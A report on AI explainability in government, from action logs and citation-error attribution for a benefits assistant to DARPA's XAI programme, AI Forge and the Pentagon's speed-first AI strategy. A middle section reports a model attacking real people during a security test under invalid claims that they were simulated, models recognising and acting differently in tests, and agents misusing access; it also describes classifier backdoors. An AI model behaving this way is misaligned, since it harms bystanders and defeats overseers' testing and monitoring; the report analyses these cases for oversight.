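Keeping an action log is much less ambitious than explaining a model's output. The log records the instructions an agent received, the model version, every search and its results, every file the agent opened or changed, and every draft and what the caseworker did with it. The software around the model should write the log, because the model's summary of its own actions could be wrong in the same way as its reasoning.

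A log records what the system did, not why, but it often helps narrow down the reason. If the log shows that the housing assistant searched for "income limit, two people" and got back only the section with the limits, then the assistant never received the rule on back pay. Engineers can fix the search without understanding the model's features. If the log shows that the assistant did retrieve the rule, they know that the search worked and the fault lies in how the model used the result.

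Some systems divide work between several agents, and logging each agent's inputs and outputs makes it possible to find where a mistake was introduced. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) does this for citation mistakes in three open-source research systems. For each of 20 research tasks, it samples up to ten sentences from every agent, sets aside those that don't need a citation and checks the rest to calculate each agent's error rate. An agency could use the same approach to learn whether its assistant tends to go wrong when summarising payslips or when writing the letter. These problems need different fixes, and the agency couldn't tell from the final letter alone which one to make.

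The record is enough to answer many audit questions, such as whether the agent opened tax records it had no permission to see, which version of the manual it used, and whether a caseworker opened the payslips before approving the draft. It is also enough when a fixed rule determines the outcome. The auditor can take the payslips from the log, subtract the $300 of back pay and conclude that the refusal was wrong. The agency can then correct the decision without knowing why the assistant got it wrong.

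The record is not enough when the legality of a decision depends on why it was made or how much weight a fact was given. Suppose the manual lets officials refuse a late claim if the tenant's excuse is "not credible", and the assistant recommends refusal. The record shows that the assistant read the tenant's letter, which mentions the tenant's country of birth, but not whether that fact affected the recommendation. To test this, the agency would have to run the case with and without the country of birth and compare the results. A caseworker would also have to judge the excuse and give their own reasons.

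In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute could establish what the model had done. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

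An agency that relied on the reasoning text in such a case would have recorded a false belief as the explanation and perhaps corrected only that belief. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications can make monitoring harder, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. For a benefits agency, that would mean counting a wrongful refusal as a failure whatever justification appears in the reasoning.

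### Models that recognise a test

Testing a model instead of explaining it works best if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Recent models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes the model's rates of recognising tests as significant and says the model doesn't always put this recognition into words. Someone who reads only the model's reasoning text will therefore miss some instances.

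The rate has since risen. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. For each transcript in an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for internal signs that the model had recognised a test, and a judge model scored the findings. In 43 percent of transcripts, the signs were connected to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how recognising a test changes what the model does, or even in which direction.

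Without that estimate, it is hard to know how much to discount a good result. A model might behave more carefully in a test than in real use. It might also behave more recklessly because it assumes the people involved are imaginary, as Mythos 5 often did in the institute's simulations.

This probably matters less for routine mistakes than for misconduct. A model that overlooks the rule on back pay because its search was poor will most likely overlook it in a test too. The agency should worry more about behaviour that depends on whether anyone is watching, such as an agent using a login it wasn't supposed to have.

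In either case, evidence from real work is better than evidence from an obviously artificial test. Before launch, the housing agency could run the assistant on current claims for a month while caseworkers still write every letter, then compare its letters with theirs. After launch, the agency could keep checking a random sample of claims, as with the fraud model. This costs more than testing on a prepared set of questions.

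### What an agency can use now

The techniques differ most in what an agency needs from its vendor.

| Technique | What the agency needs | Realistic use today |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages | The sources themselves | Checking each stated fact and rule before a letter goes out |
| Action logs | Control of the software around the model, or a contract that guarantees the records | Audits, appeals and finding faults |
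| Repeated runs with a document removed | Permission to query the model many times | Measuring whether a factor changes decisions |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text, which not every model exposes | Leads to investigate, but no proof that a factor was absent |
| Circuit tracing | The model's weights and specialist staff | Research on short prompts |
| Comparing reasoning text with circuits | The model's weights | Research only |

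Most agencies could use the first three methods, which work well for the refusal letter. A required citation to the list of excluded income might have prevented the mistake, the log would show whether the search failed, and repeated runs would show whether the note made a difference. None of these methods reveals how the model works inside. They depend more on staff time and good record-keeping, which agencies often lack, than on advances in interpretability.

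An agency that buys access to a commercial model cannot use circuit tracing on it, because vendors generally do not release the weights. The agency has to rely on what the developer reports. For example, Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 found internal signs that the model registered some of its actions as transgressive while carrying them out, but a customer cannot repeat that analysis.

An agency could run a model with public weights instead. Anthropic (2025) has released free software that draws attribution graphs for several popular ones. But the agency would need specialists to interpret the graphs, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method may well miss the computation that matters most for safety, so a clean result would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. A benefits agency has better reasons to choose such a model. It can keep the same version for years, rerun an old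 case on the exact model that handled it, and store every log itself.

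## Explainability in defence and intelligence

Defence officials have blamed slow AI adoption on the lack of explanations for AI outputs more directly than most of government has, and they have paid researchers to fix the problem. The US federal government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 argues that engineers who can't explain a model's outputs may also struggle to predict its behaviour, which makes advanced AI "challenging" to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

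On this argument, explanations matter because they make a system predictable, so they matter less if testing can show when it will fail. A benefits agency also owes reasons to the people it refuses, but a military unit doesn't give its opponents reasons or a right of appeal. Explanations in defence therefore mainly serve the people who build, approve and operate a system.

Trump's AI Action Plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* points out that this was only a recommendation. But DARPA had already run one programme on the subject and soon started another.

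### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA planned its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to the software project XAITK. David Gunning, who managed it, told the military communications association AFCEA that a black box may be fine for many commercial uses, but that some government, military and medical users need to know how the AI approached a decision.

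*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes two problem areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, software searches huge collections of images and video and recommends items to an intelligence analyst, who has to pick out the false alarms. In autonomy, an operator directs drones or other vehicles and has to decide which missions to trust them with.

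Eleven teams built explainable systems. Five worked on data analytics, three on autonomy and three on both. A team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. Some developers altered neural networks so they would learn features people could recognise. Others built models with a readable structure, or approximated a finished model by querying it, as LIME does.

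DARPA expected the most accurate models to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this expectation with a graph they call "notional", meaning it isn't based on measurements. Interpretable models can be nearly as accurate as black boxes on tabular data, but DARPA's XAI teams mostly worked with images, video and simulated missions.

The evaluation plan had four conditions. People would do a task with a system that explained every output, with the same system giving partial explanations, with the same system giving none, and with a conventional system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first and third conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. A comparison with the conventional system would also reflect differences between the models.

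The teams could then measure:

- satisfaction, by asking people how clear and useful the explanations were;
- understanding, for example by asking people to predict what the system would do next;
- task performance, by checking whether people made better decisions;
- trust, by checking whether people relied on the system when they should.

Teams could also earn extra credit for showing that users could find and correct the system's errors.

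### What the programme found

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through online platforms. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation on the results, Turek reports that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse.

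Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The civilian experiments mostly suggest the opposite, but Turek gives no figures for this finding, so it is hard to compare with theirs. Some of the XAI studies asked people to judge the AI itself, which may have made them look harder for its mistakes.

Several of the clearest successes helped developers more than operators. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier relied on the same kind of evidence as it had in training. Using these checks to correct the classifier's predictions raised its accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft and from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds.

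Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked for classifiers with a "backdoor". An attacker creates a backdoor by tampering with a model's training so that the model makes a mistake whenever a trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in an image. As of September 2020, a person using the team's explanation tool was better at finding these classifiers than automated systems alone.

Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked with radiologists on a model that detects collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. The researchers explained each of the model's decisions by showing similar images from its training data. The radiologists became better at predicting the model's answer than at identifying the condition. This could help them anticipate the model's mistakes, but only if they could also tell when its answer was wrong.

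Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), whose team took part in the programme, report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* that many agents trained by trial and error seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle and could not usefully be explained. An agent that behaves quite differently after a small change in the situation may have no consistent strategy to describe. The researchers also found that explanations had to be closely tailored to each scenario, which would make them expensive for a department with hundreds of uses for AI.

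### Four designs and no clear winner

DARPA also funded a series of experiments at Oregon State University. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, describe how the first one compared four designs. In a simple strategy game, an AI controlled a tank and chose which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants were divided between:

- no explanation;
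- a saliency map, which highlighted what the AI was focusing on;
- reward bars, which showed what the AI expected to gain from each choice;
- both the map and the bars.

Participants worked through 14 of the AI's decisions in a two-hour session. Each time, they predicted its choice before seeing it or any explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the AI worked.

Only people who saw both explanations, the bars and the map, described the AI significantly better than those who saw neither. The bars helped people predict the AI's choices more than the map did, but their success varied greatly between decisions, and there was no evidence that any group improved during the session. This result is discouraging because predictability is the main benefit the Action Plan expects from explanations, although two hours with an unfamiliar game may be too short a test.

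Dodge and colleagues suspected that people couldn't form a coherent picture of how an AI worked if it lacked a coherent model of the game. They built an AI that predicted how a battle would develop, planned ahead, and displayed its plan as a tree of possible moves. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the full tree made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the AI's reasoning, compared with 20 from the other 11, who saw a version without predictions. However, more comments don't necessarily mean better understanding.

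The researchers then realised that participants also had to invent their own way of studying the AI, so they gave participants a procedure based on the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army devised in the 1970s. Before each stretch of the game, participants wrote down what they thought should happen. They then watched it, described what had happened and why, looked at the explanation and suggested improvements.

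In a final experiment, people who used this procedure were significantly better at finding flaws in the AI's reasoning than people who had only the explanations. They found a larger share of the flaws, and more of the flaws they reported were real. The participants knew strategy games but had no background in AI, much like an officer who knows tactics but not machine learning.

The procedure made people predict before they saw the AI's choice, and civilian experiments suggest that this reduces overreliance. Dodge and colleagues did not test the prediction step separately, so it may not have caused the difference. An evaluation team could use such a procedure on recordings before or after a mission, but an operator with seconds to respond could not.

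### The case for AI Forge

In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched AI Forge, a programme that funds university research on interpretability and other subjects. They work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates advanced AI. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers, military missions need AI that can work in life-or-death situations, act faster than people can supervise it and meet strict certification standards. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff.

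DARPA's argument is only partly convincing for interpretability. Anthropic already pays researchers to trace the circuits inside its models, and any company that sells AI agents has a commercial reason to find out why they fail. The argument is stronger for needs that few other customers share, such as predicting how a model will behave in combat. In the launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge makes the more modest claim that some research is difficult for a company or a university to do alone, because it needs both the company's computing power and the university's long-term work on a mission.

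The research agenda came partly from a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA reports that they agreed on the main challenges. The officials' involvement suggests that they take the problem seriously. But the companies stand to gain from public research on their own products, and agreement on what to study doesn't show that a lack of explanations has delayed any particular system.

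### From what mattered to what will fail

The interpretability part of AI Forge has five challenges.

| Challenge | What researchers need to work out |
|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions, and how they will behave under stress |
| Long-running failures | What caused a failure after many steps, without access to the model's internals |
| Automation | How to generate explanations for different users and keep checking them as models change |
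| AI agents | How an agent set its goals, made plans, used tools and updated its memory |
| Scientific discovery | How to check an AI's scientific results when it knows more than human experts |

DARPA complains that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, and asks for methods that let operators predict what a model will do. For example, a model that detects trucks in drone footage might have been trained mostly on images of trucks on dirt roads. If an attribution method highlighted the tyre tracks behind one truck, the operator would then know that the tracks contributed to the result, but not whether the model would have found the truck without them.

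A researcher could suppress the part of the model that responds to tracks and see whether the model still detects the truck. If it doesn't, the researcher can predict that the model will miss trucks on tarmac, and then test the prediction on new images, say 100 of trucks on tarmac and 300 of trucks on dirt. If the model misses 60 trucks on tarmac and 6 on dirt, the prediction was right, though the average miss rate of 16.5 percent would have hidden the difference. The operator then knows to check footage of paved roads by eye.

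DARPA's challenge on long-running failures is closer to the situation of an agency that buys a commercial model and cannot see its weights. DARPA wants tools that continuously monitor such a system and keep records that operators can use to find the cause of a failure.

Experts can't write explanations by hand for every model and mission, but DARPA also recognises that automating them could make matters worse, because software might produce fluent explanations that don't reflect how a model works. The automation challenge therefore requires continuous checks on the explanations. The last challenge, on scientific discovery, is more about verifying a model's results than understanding the model.

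AI Forge has barely begun to fund this work. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge (2026) told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. DARPA anticipated several awards in its request for information, the formal notice to universities, and received nearly 130 responses. By late August 2026 the programme's forum had 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Each first-round project had a budget cap of $1.5 million. A year-long project that started in September 2026 would not finish until September 2027. DARPA calls it a hypothesis that this research will speed up adoption.

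### A strategy that puts speed first

The Pentagon decided not to wait for such results. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, adopted an AI strategy with the motto "speed wins". In it, the department told leaders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend.

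The strategy calls for the department to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Testing and certification are among the obstacles that the strategy targets. One of its seven priority projects, on deterrence, is supposed to produce "interpretable results", but the strategy does not require a system to explain its outputs before anyone uses it.

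The emphasis on speed also changes how many errors a cautious official should accept. In the earlier model, an official gains B from each right decision and loses L from each wrong one. If not using the system also costs D per decision, perhaps because an adversary gets ahead, the official should use it when the error rate is below:

(B + D) / (B + L)

With B = 1 and L = 90, the limit is 1.1 percent if delay does no harm (D = 0) and 11 percent if D is 9. In this invented example, the department becomes ten times more tolerant of errors without any improvement in the system or its explanations. The result depends on D, which is hard to measure and which an impatient leader could easily exaggerate.

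Explainability researchers will struggle to keep up with a 30-day schedule. Oregon State's first experiment alone took 248 hours of participants' time, and the team spent years improving its methods. If a vendor releases a new model every three months, a year-long AI Forge project could end four models behind. Methods that work on a new model with little extra effort would be much more useful to the Pentagon than a detailed study of an old one.

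### 378 uses and a shortage of staff

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, officials told the government's auditors that the Defense Department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. These include automatic target recognition and AI agents. The total is lower than NASA's for 2025, probably because the two organisations count differently. A single entry can also be very large. GenAI.mil, a platform launched in December 2025, is meant to give generative AI to all three million of the department's personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

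GAO's report is about "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department's 2022 plan for it had 64 lines of work and was based on much the same hypothesis as AI Forge, that more trustworthy systems would overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. The January 2026 strategy changed the term's emphasis, calling for "objective" models without usage policies that restrict lawful military applications.

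The Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees Responsible AI, has struggled with staffing and with coordinating the rest of the department. GAO recommended that the office address its workforce needs and define who does what, and how often officials meet, in the forum where they discuss Responsible AI problems. In August 2025 the department moved the office down a level, so its head no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary.

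GAO had raised the staffing problem in an earlier review, recommending a timeline for fully defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish, and by September 2025 it had not updated GAO. It is now recruiting young technologists for two-year terms in a "War Force" to help introduce AI (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). They may help, but many could leave soon after learning how a particular system fails.

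Agencies would still need these people if explanation methods improved. Oregon State's review procedure needs someone to run the session and others who know the task well enough to spot bad reasoning. A commander who receives a faithful explanation of a targeting model still needs staff who can test it against new images.

### Whether the military has waited for explanations

The Pentagon has fielded some AI without waiting for good explanations. In 2017, the year the XAI programme began, it established Maven, its flagship project for finding objects in images and video. Maven now directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. GenAI.mil launched a month before the AI Forge workshop and long before any AI Forge project could produce results.

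*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has emphasised the department's historical under-deployment of AI. But the January strategy attributes the slow deployment to problems with data sharing, security approvals, testing, contracts and hiring, and does not mention unexplained outputs. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against explainability as the main cause, because a strategy memo naturally concentrates on obstacles that leaders can remove by order, and they cannot make a model explainable that way.

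Opacity could still be delaying particular uses, such as agents that would help choose targets. The count of 378 uses isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't show which systems are in operation or why others are not. Better evidence would be a system that passed its performance tests but that commanders refused to use until someone could explain it. DARPA cites no such case in its argument for AI Forge's interpretability research.

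The systems the Pentagon has fielded most readily tend to leave time for a person to check the output. An analyst can look at the image Maven flagged, for example, and an officer can reread a draft. An operator who can't check an output in time can't read an explanation of it either, so for those uses the military needs to know before the mission when the system will fail.
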